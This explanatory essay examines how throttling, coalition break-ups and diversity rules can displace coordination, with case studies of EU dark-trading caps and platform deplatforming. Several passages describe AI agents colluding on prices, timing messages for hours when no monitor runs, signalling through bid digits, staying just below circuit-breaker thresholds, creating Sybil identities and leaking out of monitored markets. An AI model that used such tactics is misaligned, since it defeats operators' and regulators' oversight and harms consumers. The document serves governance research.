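# How restricting, breaking up or diversifying groups of agents can move their coordination elsewhere

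## What displacement is and why interventions cause it

Agents coordinate when they choose actions that fit together. They may be people, firms or computer programs, and they may coordinate by agreement or by observing each other's behaviour. Much coordination is useful, as when traders settle on a common marketplace or AI agents divide a task among themselves. It becomes collusion when it benefits the agents involved at the expense of others or against the rules of the system. Collusion can be tacit, meaning that the agents coordinate without talking to each other. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can each learn that undercutting the other never pays, and both then charge more.

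Competition regulators, stock exchanges, online platforms and companies that run many AI agents together all try to limit harmful coordination. An intervention is any change such an authority makes to a system's rules, channels or membership to alter how its agents behave. A channel is any means of exchanging information, including prices, bids and shared files. One common intervention is throttling, which limits how much, how fast or with whom agents may communicate or trade through a channel. Another is breaking up a coalition, a set of agents that act together for a joint gain, by banning the arrangement or removing members. A third is a diversity requirement, a rule or reward that favours many distinct participants, owners or AI models over a few.

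Any of these interventions may work as the authority hoped. But if the authority throttles a channel, agents may coordinate off the platform, where the authority can't see them. Breaking up one coalition may shift power to another. And if a rule rewards having many separate participants, one party may create several identities and present them as independent, which computer scientists call Sybil identities.

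### Displacement, deterrence and diffusion of benefits

The vocabulary for these outcomes comes from criminology, where the standard objection to clearing drug dealers off a street corner is that they will move to the next one. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police departments, defines displacement as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of a prevention effort, and reports that research finds it the exception rather than the rule. For agents of any kind, displacement is targeted behaviour that continues in another place, time, form or group because of the intervention. If a cartel had already begun moving its discussions to an encrypted app before the regulator raided its offices, the move would not count as displacement because the raid did not cause it.

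Authorities usually want deterrence, in which the targeted behaviour stops because of the intervention and does not reappear elsewhere. Sometimes the behaviour also falls in places or groups that the intervention did not cover, which is called diffusion of benefits. Guerette gives the example of a project against commercial burglary that also reduces shoplifting, and explains that offenders who hear of a crackdown but cannot tell how far it extends stay away from more places than the police are watching. Similarly, if an online marketplace started auditing the pricing programs of electronics sellers, toy sellers might also price more cautiously.

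Criminologists usually list five types of displacement and sometimes add a sixth. Each has a counterpart among agents.

| Type | What changes | Example among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | Pricing bots that one marketplace has expelled fix prices on another |
| Temporal | The time | AI agents save their planning messages for the hours when no monitor runs |
| Target | The victim | A bidding ring leaves large contracts, which auditors now check, and rigs small ones |
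| Tactical | The method | Agents that have lost their chat channel signal through the last digits of their bids |
| Offence | The kind of wrongdoing | Sellers that can no longer fix prices divide up the customers |
| Perpetrator | Who does it | An operator removes a colluding agent, and its replacement takes up the practice |

Guerette objects to the last entry. He uses "displacement" only for the changes that offenders make in order to keep offending, and calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement". The distinction is sensible for someone studying offenders, but it matters less to an authority that wants to know whether the harm has stopped, so the wider definition above includes behaviour that continues in another group. Behaviour that persists after a group's members change is also a problem with AI agents. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models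 (the AI systems behind chatbots), concludes that replacing a flagged agent is not enough while the incentive to collude remains, because the agents left behind keep the behaviour and collusion re-forms around them.

### When behaviour changes in kind

An intervention can disappoint without causing displacement. For example, it can shift a system from one equilibrium to another, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. The same agents may then stay in the same place and use the same channel but do something different.

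In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents set prices against each other over many rounds. Two identical agents, both told to care about long-run profit, settled about 22% above the competitive price. Several kinds of mismatch between the agents weakened collusion, but when a large model was paired with a smaller one, prices still ended 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following. A regulator that required a mix of model sizes and then searched other markets for displaced collusion could find none and conclude that the rule had worked, although customers were paying almost as much as before. The experiment compared different pairs and did not intervene in an existing one, so it indicates where prices can settle under such a mix, but not how a colluding pair would get there.

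An intervention can also aim to change the equilibrium. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives an example from French mobile telephony, based on work by the economists Bourreau, Sun and Verboven. Before 2012, the three incumbent operators coordinated to keep low-cost offers off the market, since cheap plans would have reduced sales of their own expensive ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered, the incumbents launched cheap brands to defend their market share, and holding back such offers was no longer profitable. The coordination ended because the conditions that sustained it had gone, and it did not move to another market.

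To detect displacement, the authority has to look beyond the target. It can detect a new equilibrium at the target itself by checking whether the harm, such as high prices, continues after the banned conduct has stopped.

### Why agents move: a model with two channels

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps explain why the same kind of intervention sometimes deters coordination and sometimes displaces it. Suppose 100 agents differ in how much they gain from coordinating, and that this gain, v, is spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that ten agents have a gain between 0 and 1, ten between 1 and 2, and so on. They can coordinate through channel 1, which the authority watches, at a cost of 2, or through channel 2, which the authority cannot see, at a cost of 5. These costs include effort and the risk of punishment as well as money. Each agent picks the channel with the lower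 cost and coordinates only if its gain exceeds that cost.

At the start, the 80 agents with v above 2 coordinate, and they all use channel 1. The authority then makes channel 1 more expensive.

| Cost of channel 1 | Agents on channel 1 | Agents on channel 2 | Share of the original 80 that stop | Share that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (before) | 80 | 0 | – | – |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Just under 5 | 50 | 0 | 37.5% | 0% |
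| 8 | 0 | 50 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

If the cost of channel 1 rises to 4, the quarter of coordinators with gains between 2 and 4 stop. The rest stay on channel 1, because it still costs less than channel 2. If the cost rises to 8, agents with gains between 2 and 5 stop, which is 30 of the 80, or 37.5%. The other 50 switch to channel 2, where the cost is 5.

So the stronger throttle leaves less coordination in total, 50 agents against 60, but all of it is outside channel 1. An authority with records only for channel 1 would report that coordination had fallen from 80 agents to zero. It might not mind that the remaining coordination had moved elsewhere. Guerette's slides, *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, quote a police officer on offenders who go to other places: "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care."

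In the row for a cost just under 5, the throttle already stops everyone whom a cost of 8 would stop, and the 50 remaining coordinators are still in view. Raising the cost past 5 deters nobody else and only moves those coordinators to channel 2, so the cost of channel 2 limits how much the throttle can deter. To deter more of them, an authority has to raise the cost of channel 2 as well, or reduce what agents gain from coordinating. It will rarely know at what cost coordinators will switch, because that depends on a channel it cannot see.

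Guerette similarly argues that offenders shift to new crimes only when the reward justifies the risk and effort. He says this depends on how motivated they are, how well they know the alternatives and what opportunities are nearby. If the local supermarket installs new security, a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant one, but someone who steals to pay for an addiction might. Offenders also tend to stay close to the places and methods they know, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay, although Guerette warns that there is little empirical evidence for it.

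The model leaves out some of this friction. It assumes that every agent knows channel 2 exists and what it costs. If news of the crackdown led agents to believe, wrongly, that channel 2 now costs 7, then with channel 1 at 8, only the 30 agents with gains above 7 would move, and 50 would stop. The same uncertainty that produces diffusion of benefits would have reduced displacement by two fifths. The model also treats each agent's choice as separate, but an agent that switches to channel 2 alone has nobody there to coordinate with. This may keep a whole group on channel 1 for a while, then lead the rest to follow once enough members have switched.

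### The net effect

Whether displacement ruins an intervention depends on how much there is and how harmful it is. A simple formula puts the two together:

net effect = R − wD

The net reduction in harm is R − wD, where R is the reduction in harmful acts at the target, D is the increase elsewhere that the intervention caused, and w is the harm of one displaced act relative to one at the target. Suppose an intervention removes 60 collusive deals from one marketplace but causes 30 more on another, each 1.5 times as harmful. The net reduction is 60 − 1.5 × 30, or the equivalent of 15 deals at the target. Displacement has cancelled three quarters of the apparent gain, but the intervention still has some benefit before subtracting its own costs. If w were 2, the net reduction would be zero.

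Guerette gives a simpler example, in which crime falls by 100 offences in the target area and rises by 50 in the comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. This sets w at 1, but his discussion gives reasons to let w vary. He calls displacement benign when the relocated crime does less harm than the original, for instance because robbers turn to petty theft, a street market moves from a residential area to a remote one, or losses are spread over many people instead of falling on a few repeat victims. Malign displacement makes matters worse, through more serious offences, a greater volume of crime or more vulnerable victims. In the formula, changes in volume affect D and the other changes affect w. For groups of agents, w may also be high because coordination that has moved to a hidden channel may last longer, since nobody is in a position to interrupt it.

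The weight on D can reverse the ranking of two interventions. In the two-channel model, the milder throttle has R = 20 and D = 0, for a net effect of 20. The stronger one has R = 80 and D = 50, so its net effect is 30 if acts on the two channels are equally harmful. If a hidden act does 1.2 times the harm, the two throttles have equal net effects, and above 1.6 the stronger one is worse than leaving channel 1 alone. When benefits diffuse, D is negative and the net effect exceeds the reduction at the target.

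D is usually the hardest number to obtain. Guerette notes that offenders may move to jurisdictions that share no data or to offences that victims seldom report, so a study can find no displacement simply because it couldn't detect it.

### Proposals for AI agents

Researchers have begun to recommend interventions of this kind for AI. In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a broad case for them in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents that pass work among themselves. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a report that none could have written alone. Testing each agent separately would miss general ability that emerges this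 way, so Tomašev and colleagues want to govern the market in which the agents deal with each other.

Several of their measures would restrict agents' activity. Automated circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The responses would escalate from higher transaction costs or rate limits on particular agents or sub-markets to a pause on all non-essential activity. Firewalls would divide the market into compartments, so that an agent in a sub-market for running code could call one in a sub-market for data access only through a slow, monitored gateway. They also propose that no agent, owner or collective should amass an outsized share of power and computing resources, and they suggest research into levelling mechanisms that keep the population diverse. To prevent false identities, they would give every agent an unforgeable cryptographic identifier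 tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents help to create.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that advanced agents will likely keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing their bursts of transactions so that no circuit breaker trips. In the terms used above, this is temporal displacement on a very small scale. They propose changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. They say less about agents leaving the market altogether. They want international agreements so that misaligned agents find "no safe havens", and they propose insulating the market from the open internet, which would make channel 2 harder to use. But the market is valuable only because it can affect the outside world, and every connection that makes it useful is also a possible way out. They call this the leakage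 problem and leave it unsolved.

That gap matters because the framework relies on defence in depth, with many imperfect safeguards that ideally do not fail together. An agent that evades a rate limit still has a verified identity and a reputation to lose, but if its owner moves it to an unregulated market, it escapes the rate limit, the identity check and the reputation system at once.

The January 2026 paper by Idowu and colleagues sorts the tools that human societies use against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and proposes an AI version of each. The market-design tools are closest to the three interventions. Designers could limit agents to task-related messages, have them act simultaneously, as in a sealed-bid auction, or delay and aggregate what they learn about rivals. They could regularly add new agents and move existing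 ones between groups, so that partnerships don't have time to form. They could also use models from different developers, since copies of one model are more likely to make the same choice without communicating.

Idowu and colleagues warn more explicitly than the DeepMind team about all three outcomes of concern. Agents without a direct channel may coordinate through timing, the order of their actions or subtle correlations in their outputs, and activity discouraged on strict platforms may move to those with lighter rules. Restrictions may concentrate influence among the agents best at working under them, which could recreate collusion in a new form. A developer whose "Model A" has been sanctioned can also alter it by 1% and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. This is a Sybil problem spread over time, with one party appearing as several in succession. Idowu and colleagues describe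 their analysis as primarily conceptual, so these are reasoned expectations, and they don't estimate how often any of them would happen.

Many financial firms may come to rely on similar models, so proposals in finance focus on diversity. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) tentatively suggests capping the correlation between the AI models of systemically important institutions at 0.5. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) proposes that institutions report a "model diversity ratio". It also cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that an overly prescriptive diversity rule could make firms more alike by narrowing the range of algorithms they are allowed to use.

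*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tests some of these interventions in SWARM, a simulation framework in which agents trade under transaction taxes, circuit breakers and random audits. SWARM assigns each interaction a probability of being beneficial and measures the system's toxicity as the average probability of harm among accepted interactions. Total welfare was more than 40% lower under strict rules, and the system was no safer. However, the strict scenario also contained an adversarial agent that the baseline lacked, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the rules. One scenario included "threshold dancers", agents that operate close to the limits, much as Tomašev and colleagues predict. SWARM measures only interactions within a single population, so an agent that moved its business to another market would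 drop out of the figures.

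## Capping dark trading on European stock markets

On a public, or "lit", stock exchange, traders can see the best prices at which others are offering to buy and sell, and how many shares they want to trade at each price. In dark trading, an order stays hidden until it executes. Unlike most hidden coordination, dark trading leaves a record, because the venue publishes each trade afterwards. Researchers can therefore count dark trades and see which other venues gain trades when a regulator restricts one kind of dark trading.

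Dark trading lets buyers and sellers find each other without alerting everyone else. It is legal and is not collusion. The European Union capped it in 2018 because regulators feared that too much of it would make public prices less reliable.

### Why investors hide their orders

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. If other traders see the whole order, they may sell first and push the price down before the fund has finished. The fund's broker therefore uses an algorithm to split the order into small pieces and spread them over time and across venues. *Banning Dark Pools* (Neumeier, Gozluklu and colleagues, 2021), a paper for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), studied large investors' orders of at least £100,000 in UK shares. The average order was worth about £1 million and took 166 trades and more than four hours to complete.

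Many of those pieces go to dark pools, private venues that match hidden orders at the midpoint between the best public buying and selling prices. If the best prices on the lit exchange are €10.00 to sell at and €10.10 to buy at, both sides of a dark-pool trade get €10.05. But a dark pool may have nobody to trade with, so investors tend to try dark venues first and turn to the exchange as time runs out. Neumeier and colleagues found that dark venues handled 42% of trades in the first fifth of an order and 19% by the end. Trading costs averaged 12 basis points (hundredths of 1%), and were about one basis point lower for orders with ten percentage points more of their trading in dark pools.

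Dark pools copy their prices from the lit market and add little to them, so regulators worried that if too many traders hid their orders, public prices would rest on fewer orders and might become less accurate. That would hurt everyone who relies on those prices, including users of dark pools. It was never clear how much dark trading was too much. Research on the Australian market by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that moderate amounts helped and that harm began above about 10% of volume. FCA research from 2017, described in *FCA Research Queries MiFID II Dark Caps* (Basar, 2017), found no evidence of harm in the UK at the level the EU had chosen for its cap.

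### The double volume cap

Under the EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect on 3 January 2018, a trading venue needs a waiver to keep orders hidden. The double volume cap limited the use of two of these waivers. Dark pools use the reference price waiver when they copy the midpoint, and the negotiated trade waiver covers deals that two parties agree privately and then formalise on a venue.

The cap had two limits, both measured over the previous 12 months. If one venue used the waivers for more than 4% of all EU trading in a stock, it lost them for that stock for six months, but investors could send their orders to another dark pool. If all venues together exceeded 8%, every venue lost the waivers for that stock, which closed all dark pools to small orders in it. Large orders were exempt, with a threshold between €15,000 and €650,000 depending on how heavily the stock traded.

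Poor data from the venues delayed the first suspensions until 12 March 2018. By early September the cap had suspended dark trading in more than 1,300 instruments, mainly shares. The EU had adopted the rules in 2014, which gave the industry years to prepare. Exchanges developed new kinds of auction, dark pools applied for the large-order waiver, and high-speed trading firms such as Virtu and Citadel set up as dealers.

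### Where the volume went

In *Quasi-Dark Trading*, Johann, Putnins and colleagues (2019) followed 614 European stocks that were under suspension from March and 468 that were not. They use "quasi-dark" for venues that show traders some information before a trade, but less than a lit exchange does. The suspended stocks were smaller on average and already traded less on lit exchanges, so the researchers gave more weight to unsuspended stocks with similar characteristics. They then compared how trading in the two groups changed from the eight weeks before the ban to the two months after it.

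The table gives each venue type's average share of trading, in per cent, and the estimated effect of the ban in percentage points.

| Venue type | Suspended: before | Suspended: after | Not suspended: before | Not suspended: after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark pools (reference price waiver) | 5.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | – |
| Large block trades in the dark | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
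| Periodic auctions | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +1.3 |
| Dealers trading on their own account | 18.9 | 21.3 | 14.5 | 16.8 | +0.8 |
| Public order books | 46.5 | 43.9 | 57.9 | 53.7 | +1.2 |
| Scheduled exchange auctions | 6.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 5.4 | Not significant |
| Over the counter | 20.1 | 21.7 | 18.8 | 20.0 | Not significant |

Johann and colleagues estimate that the ban raised the share of trading on public order books by 1.2 percentage points and the combined share of block trades, periodic auctions and dealers by 2.7 points. They describe the shift to these less transparent venues as almost three times the shift to public ones, although their unrounded estimates give a ratio of about 2.3. Roughly 30% of the volume that moved therefore went to public order books. The estimates adjust for a wider decline in the public share, which fell from 46.5% to 43.9% in the suspended stocks but fell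 further in stocks that investors could still trade in dark pools.

The evidence is strongest for periodic auctions. When the researchers compared stocks just above the 8% limit with stocks just below it, periodic auctions still gained 0.9 points and block trades gained at least one point. The estimated gain for public order books was also about one point, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither was any gain for dealers.

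Another 24 stocks provided a further check. They should have been suspended in March but were not suspended until April, because venues had submitted wrong or incomplete data. In March their trading did not change significantly compared with other unsuspended stocks. After they were suspended in April, periodic auctions and dealers gained a larger share of their trading.

Trading costs hardly changed. Johann and colleagues found no significant change in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, or in the number of shares available at those prices. Their estimates rule out a change in spreads of more than about 0.7 basis points, when the average trade in a suspended stock had cost 13 basis points. There were weak signs that public prices became slightly slower to absorb information, the opposite of what the EU intended. Investors seem to have expected a better result,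 since suspended stocks rose about 0.25% more than the others on the first trading day after the EU published the list. That difference disappeared when the ban began.

### Why the alternatives could replace dark pools

Periodic auctions on these venues are very short and can take place many times a day. In one common design, an investor's order stays hidden until a matching order arrives, and the venue then runs an auction lasting less than a second. During the auction, the venue publishes a likely price and volume, but not how much others want to buy or sell at each price. The investor can tie the order to the midpoint, as in a dark pool. A periodic auction therefore offers nearly the same secrecy as a dark pool at nearly the same price, but MiFID II classes it as lit.

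The other venues were less close substitutes for dark pools. A block trade is fully hidden, but the investor must be willing to trade a large amount at once, which may explain why block trades gained much less volume than the dark pools lost. Systematic internalisers, which are dealers that regularly fill client orders from their own stock of shares, also keep orders off the public book, but they must publish quotes for small volumes and can choose whom they deal with.

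Neumeier and colleagues found that, during the ban, executing an extra ten percentage points of an order in periodic auctions was associated with costs 1.2 basis points lower, close to the saving from dark pools when those were open. Periodic auctions gave no measurable saving while investors could still use dark pools. The auction design was evidently not enough to produce the saving, and the auctions probably became useful only once the dark pools' former customers were there to trade with. Because the EU closed every dark pool in a stock on the same day, the investors it was trying to restrict did not have to move alone.

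### What the FCA and ESMA studies add

The FCA study also found that periodic auctions gained, but it found more movement towards transparent trading. Neumeier and colleagues compared 257 suspended UK stocks with 72 others. They estimated gains of 1.2 points for periodic auctions, 1.3 for lit order books and 1.1 for the exchange's scheduled auctions, where Johann and colleagues had found no effect. They found no significant gain for dealers or block trades.

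They could also follow individual large investors. Those who had relied most on dark pools turned mainly to public order books. Compared with investors who had used dark pools little, they raised the share of their trading on these lit venues by 12.3 percentage points and in periodic auctions by 6.8. These investors accounted for only about a tenth of trading, so others may have behaved differently.

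Their overall costs did not change significantly either, but this estimate is much less precise than the one for spreads. It is compatible with a rise or fall of about five basis points, which is large relative to the average cost of 12. Neumeier and colleagues suggest that more expensive trading on lit venues may have offset the savings from periodic auctions.

Economists at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which published the lists of suspended shares, reached a more favourable conclusion. In *DVC mechanism*, Guagliano, Guillaumie and colleagues (2020) estimate that turnover on lit markets rose by about 10% in suspended shares compared with others, and that spreads narrowed. Both results held when they matched each suspended share with a similar unsuspended one. Neither result appeared in a test that followed each wave of suspensions for only 20 trading days, and they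 advise treating their figures as a guide to the direction of the effects, not their exact size.

A 10% rise is hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Johann and colleagues, who found a gain of 1.2 points on a public share of 46.5%, an increase of about 2.5%. A 10% gain for lit markets and scheduled auctions would be about five points, or nearly everything the dark pools had lost. Little of that lost share would be left to account for the growth of periodic auctions, unless total trading also rose. The results may differ partly because the ESMA study ran until September and the other stopped in May. In the UK data, the lit share fell by 2.5 points when the ban ended, more than it had gained at the start, so the benefit may have grown over the six months.

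The end of the ban also shows how closely investors linked periodic auctions and dark pools. Guagliano and colleagues tracked 608 shares for which dark trading was suspended from March to September. Periodic auctions grew from 0.7% of the recorded volume to over 4%. As soon as dark pools reopened, the auctions' share fell to 3%, while trading under the two waivers jumped from zero to almost 4%.

### Who stopped, who moved and whether it mattered

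Johann and colleagues found no significant change in total turnover, so few investors seem to have stopped trading. By their estimates, about 30% of the volume that left the dark pools moved to open trading, as the EU wanted, and the other 70% went to venues where orders remained at least partly hidden. The open share was higher in the FCA's figures for large investors.

The case departs from the two-channel model in two ways. First, the model treats the cost of the second channel as fixed, but exchanges and trading firms had a commercial reason to reduce it and several years to do so. Second, the model implies that everyone returns once the first channel is cheap again, but in the UK, periodic auctions had 0.5% of trading in the affected stocks before the ban and 1.5% after it ended. Their share also grew by 0.7 points in stocks that were never suspended, so a direct comparison attributes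 only about 0.3 points of the lasting gain to the ban. That estimate may be too low, because if the ban attracted enough customers to make periodic auctions worthwhile for all stocks, it also affected trading in the unsuspended ones.

The move to periodic auctions did little visible harm. These auctions reveal slightly more than dark pools, so moving a trade from one to the other probably did not make public prices worse. The FCA study also identified 30 investors whose trades tended to predict the next day's price. During the ban, they sent 11% of their volume to periodic auctions, compared with 16% for similar investors without that record. If hidden orders come mostly from people with no special information, hiding them does less damage to the accuracy of public prices.

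The intervention's benefit is equally uncertain, because dark trading may have done little damage at 8% of volume. Johann and colleagues' evidence indicates a net effect close to zero, and ESMA's indicates a modest improvement. Neither study tracked whether investors moved to derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a share's price. Neumeier and colleagues note that many hedge funds trade UK shares through derivatives, but that their own data on these trades were too poor to use for individual investors.

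### From two caps to one

ESMA opened an inquiry in November 2018 into whether traders were using periodic auctions to get around the cap. In June 2019 it decided to focus on how much information these auctions reveal before a trade and how they set prices. The EU later replaced the cap with a single limit. According to ESMA's *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025), trading under the reference price waiver can make up at most 7% of EU trading in a stock over 12 months, and a breach suspends the waiver for that stock for three months. FX News Group's *Cboe Europe to implement changes to Volume Cap Mechanism* reports that the exchange operator Cboe would apply the first suspensions from 14 October 2025 and reject orders using the waiver in capped stocks.

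The new cap may be no looser for many stocks. Those suspended in 2018 had traded an average of 7.9% of their volume under the reference price waiver alone, which is above the new limit too. The data should be better, though, because Funds Europe reports that ESMA now calculates the percentages from transaction reports that national regulators collect. It previously used figures from the venues, and errors in those figures delayed the first cap.

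After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom abolished its double cap through the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Dark trading in a share that trades in both places can now be suspended in the EU but still allowed in the UK. The suspended trading could therefore move to the UK, which was not an option in 2018, although EU rules on where investment firms may trade shares limit this.

Systematic internalisers expect the single cap to push dark volume into periodic auctions again, according to Global Trading's *ESMA transparency changes set to backfire, SIs say*. They have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with those auctions for orders and the same reform tightened their own duty to publish quotes. The events of 2018 make the forecast plausible, but testing it would require volume figures since October 2025 for dealers and block trades as well as auctions. ESMA's volume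 shares for the first cap left out dealers and block trades.

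## Removing online communities from their platform

Researchers could follow investors from one stock-trading venue to another because the venues publish their trades. A social media company can see only its own site, so when it shuts down a hateful community, it can't tell which members gave up and which carried on elsewhere. Studies of three such removals reached different conclusions, partly because some researchers could see more of what happened afterward than others could.

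### Reddit's 2015 bans

In 2015 Reddit closed several of its user-run forums, called subreddits, under a new anti-harassment policy. The largest was r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing pictures of overweight people, which had more than 150,000 subscribers. Another was r/CoonTown, a racist forum with fewer subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied what the forums' members did on Reddit afterwards.

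The researchers studied 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate that year, and 3,347 from r/CoonTown. They matched each member with someone who had posted only in other forums that members also used. The matched accounts were similar in age, number of posts and score from other users' votes. If the members changed and their matches did not, the ban was the likely cause.

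After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate group stopped posting on Reddit, versus 10% of its comparison group. The figures for r/CoonTown were 19% and 16%. Members who stayed posted about as much as the comparison groups but used far fewer hateful words. The researchers had listed the words most typical of each forum and narrowed the lists by hand to 18 and 23 terms used mainly as hate speech. Use of these terms fell by 91% among r/fatpeoplehate members and 81% among r/CoonTown members, relative to the comparison groups.

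Part of that fall was automatic, because the "before" figures include posts in the banned forums, where members had used most of these words. The forums that members turned to instead provide better evidence. Former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other subreddits, and r/CoonTown members did so in 275. Neither the arrivals nor the existing users there began using significantly more of the hateful words. The word lists came from posts written before the ban, so they would miss any new slang, but the behaviour seems mostly to have stopped within Reddit.

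The r/fatpeoplehate community continued on a smaller scale outside Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of its usernames on Voat, an imitation of Reddit with very little moderation. They concluded that Reddit had made these people "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet less hateful.

Later figures suggest this was too pessimistic. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 180 interactions in the corresponding Voat community in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. But r/fatpeoplehate had received 1.2 million posts in a little over five months, or about 680,000 every 90 days. If the two datasets count activity in roughly the same way, the Voat community had about 7% of the original's volume. Monti and colleagues, in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, also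 found that people who moved to Voat generally posted less there than they had on Reddit. Members may have gone to other sites too, which neither comparison would capture.

### Two communities that built their own websites

Reddit banned r/Incels, a subreddit for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The communities' organisers set up replacement websites, incels.co and thedonald.win. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compares the 120 days before each of these dates on Reddit with the 120 days after it on the new site.

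They estimated the immediate effect by fitting one line to daily activity before the intervention and another to activity after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. The table shows the gap between the lines as a percentage of average daily activity before the intervention.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting, before and after | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Total posts, before and after | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |
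| Immediate change in daily posts | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Immediate change in daily active users | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Immediate change in daily newcomers | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |

Two of the falls exceed 100% because r/Incels was growing quickly and, by the time of the ban, was much busier than its four-month average.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the large immediate falls in activity, but the totals are less encouraging because posting recovered over the following months. Incels.co ended up with 15% more posts than the subreddit had received before the ban, written by about an eighth as many people. On thedonald.win the total was only 10% lower, although part of that recovery came from a surge of posts after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

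The loss of newcomers may matter more in the long run. On the fitted lines, the Incel community fell from about 225 new usernames a day to about 10, with no sign of recovery. The community was harder to discover on a separate website than it had been on Reddit.

The researchers also looked for signs of radicalisation. They used software to score posts for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive others away, and counted words that express anger or group identity. Among the Trump community's posts that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats or leftists, the share that were toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42%. The community's use of "we" and similar words rose by a third. The Incel community showed little consistent change.

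### Changed members or changed membership

When a community shrinks, it can become more extreme on average but produce less harmful material in total, even if none of the remaining members change. Suppose a community has 80 mild members and 20 aggressive ones, who each write 100 posts. If 1% of the mild members' posts and 6% of the aggressive members' posts are toxic, then 2% of all posts are toxic. If 60 mild members leave and the others post as before, that share rises to 3.5%, but the number of toxic posts falls from 200 to 140.

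To find out which had happened, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites. They found 8,651 matches for the Trump community and 286 for the Incel one, which let them compare the same people before and after the move.

The new sites had more posts per person because casual members had dropped out, leaving the more committed ones. The matched members of r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit in the four months before the move, against 37 for all members. For r/Incels, the averages were 320 and 20. After moving, a typical matched member posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less in the Incel one.

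Among matched members of the Trump community, however, the share of toxic posts rose by about a third, so the change in membership cannot explain all of the increase in toxicity. In the Incel group the rise was about 10% and not statistically significant.

The increase in toxicity doesn't show that the move made anyone's beliefs more extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that members became more toxic because Reddit's moderation no longer applied. If so, people may have written what they would previously have held back. The toxicity comparison covers only people with at least one toxic post on both sites, and there was no similar group that stayed on Reddit. American politics became more heated during 2020, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

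*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compares users of Gettr, a fringe platform, who had been banned from Twitter with matched Gettr users who still had their Twitter accounts. The two groups looked alike except in how active they were on Gettr and how long they stayed. This is some evidence that a ban mainly affects how much people use the new platform, at least for the verified users in the study.

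The membership of the receiving site changes as well. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six Voat forums on ordinary subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. The forums' average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 by mid-2018. People who had arrived since the latest major Reddit ban made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, but only about 3% of them became as well connected as the most connected tenth of existing users. The newcomers seem to have changed these forums through their numbers, but the researchers couldn't tell which arrivals came from banned communities, and Voat's lax rules might have made its forums more toxic even without them.

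### Parler's closure

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, and on 11 January Amazon stopped hosting it. It stayed offline until 25 February.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) covers much more of what people did after the removal than the Reddit studies could. It uses records from 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users whom the market research company Nielsen pays to have tracking software on their devices. These records include visits to Parler and ten other fringe platforms, even by people who read without posting.

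Total activity on fringe platforms was higher while Parler was offline than before, but the Capitol attack had also drawn attention to all these sites. To separate the effect of Parler's absence from that of the attack, the researchers compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with people who had used other fringe platforms but hardly used Parler. They matched the groups on demographics and earlier activity.

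| Effect of the closure on the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe platforms together | Not significant | Not significant |

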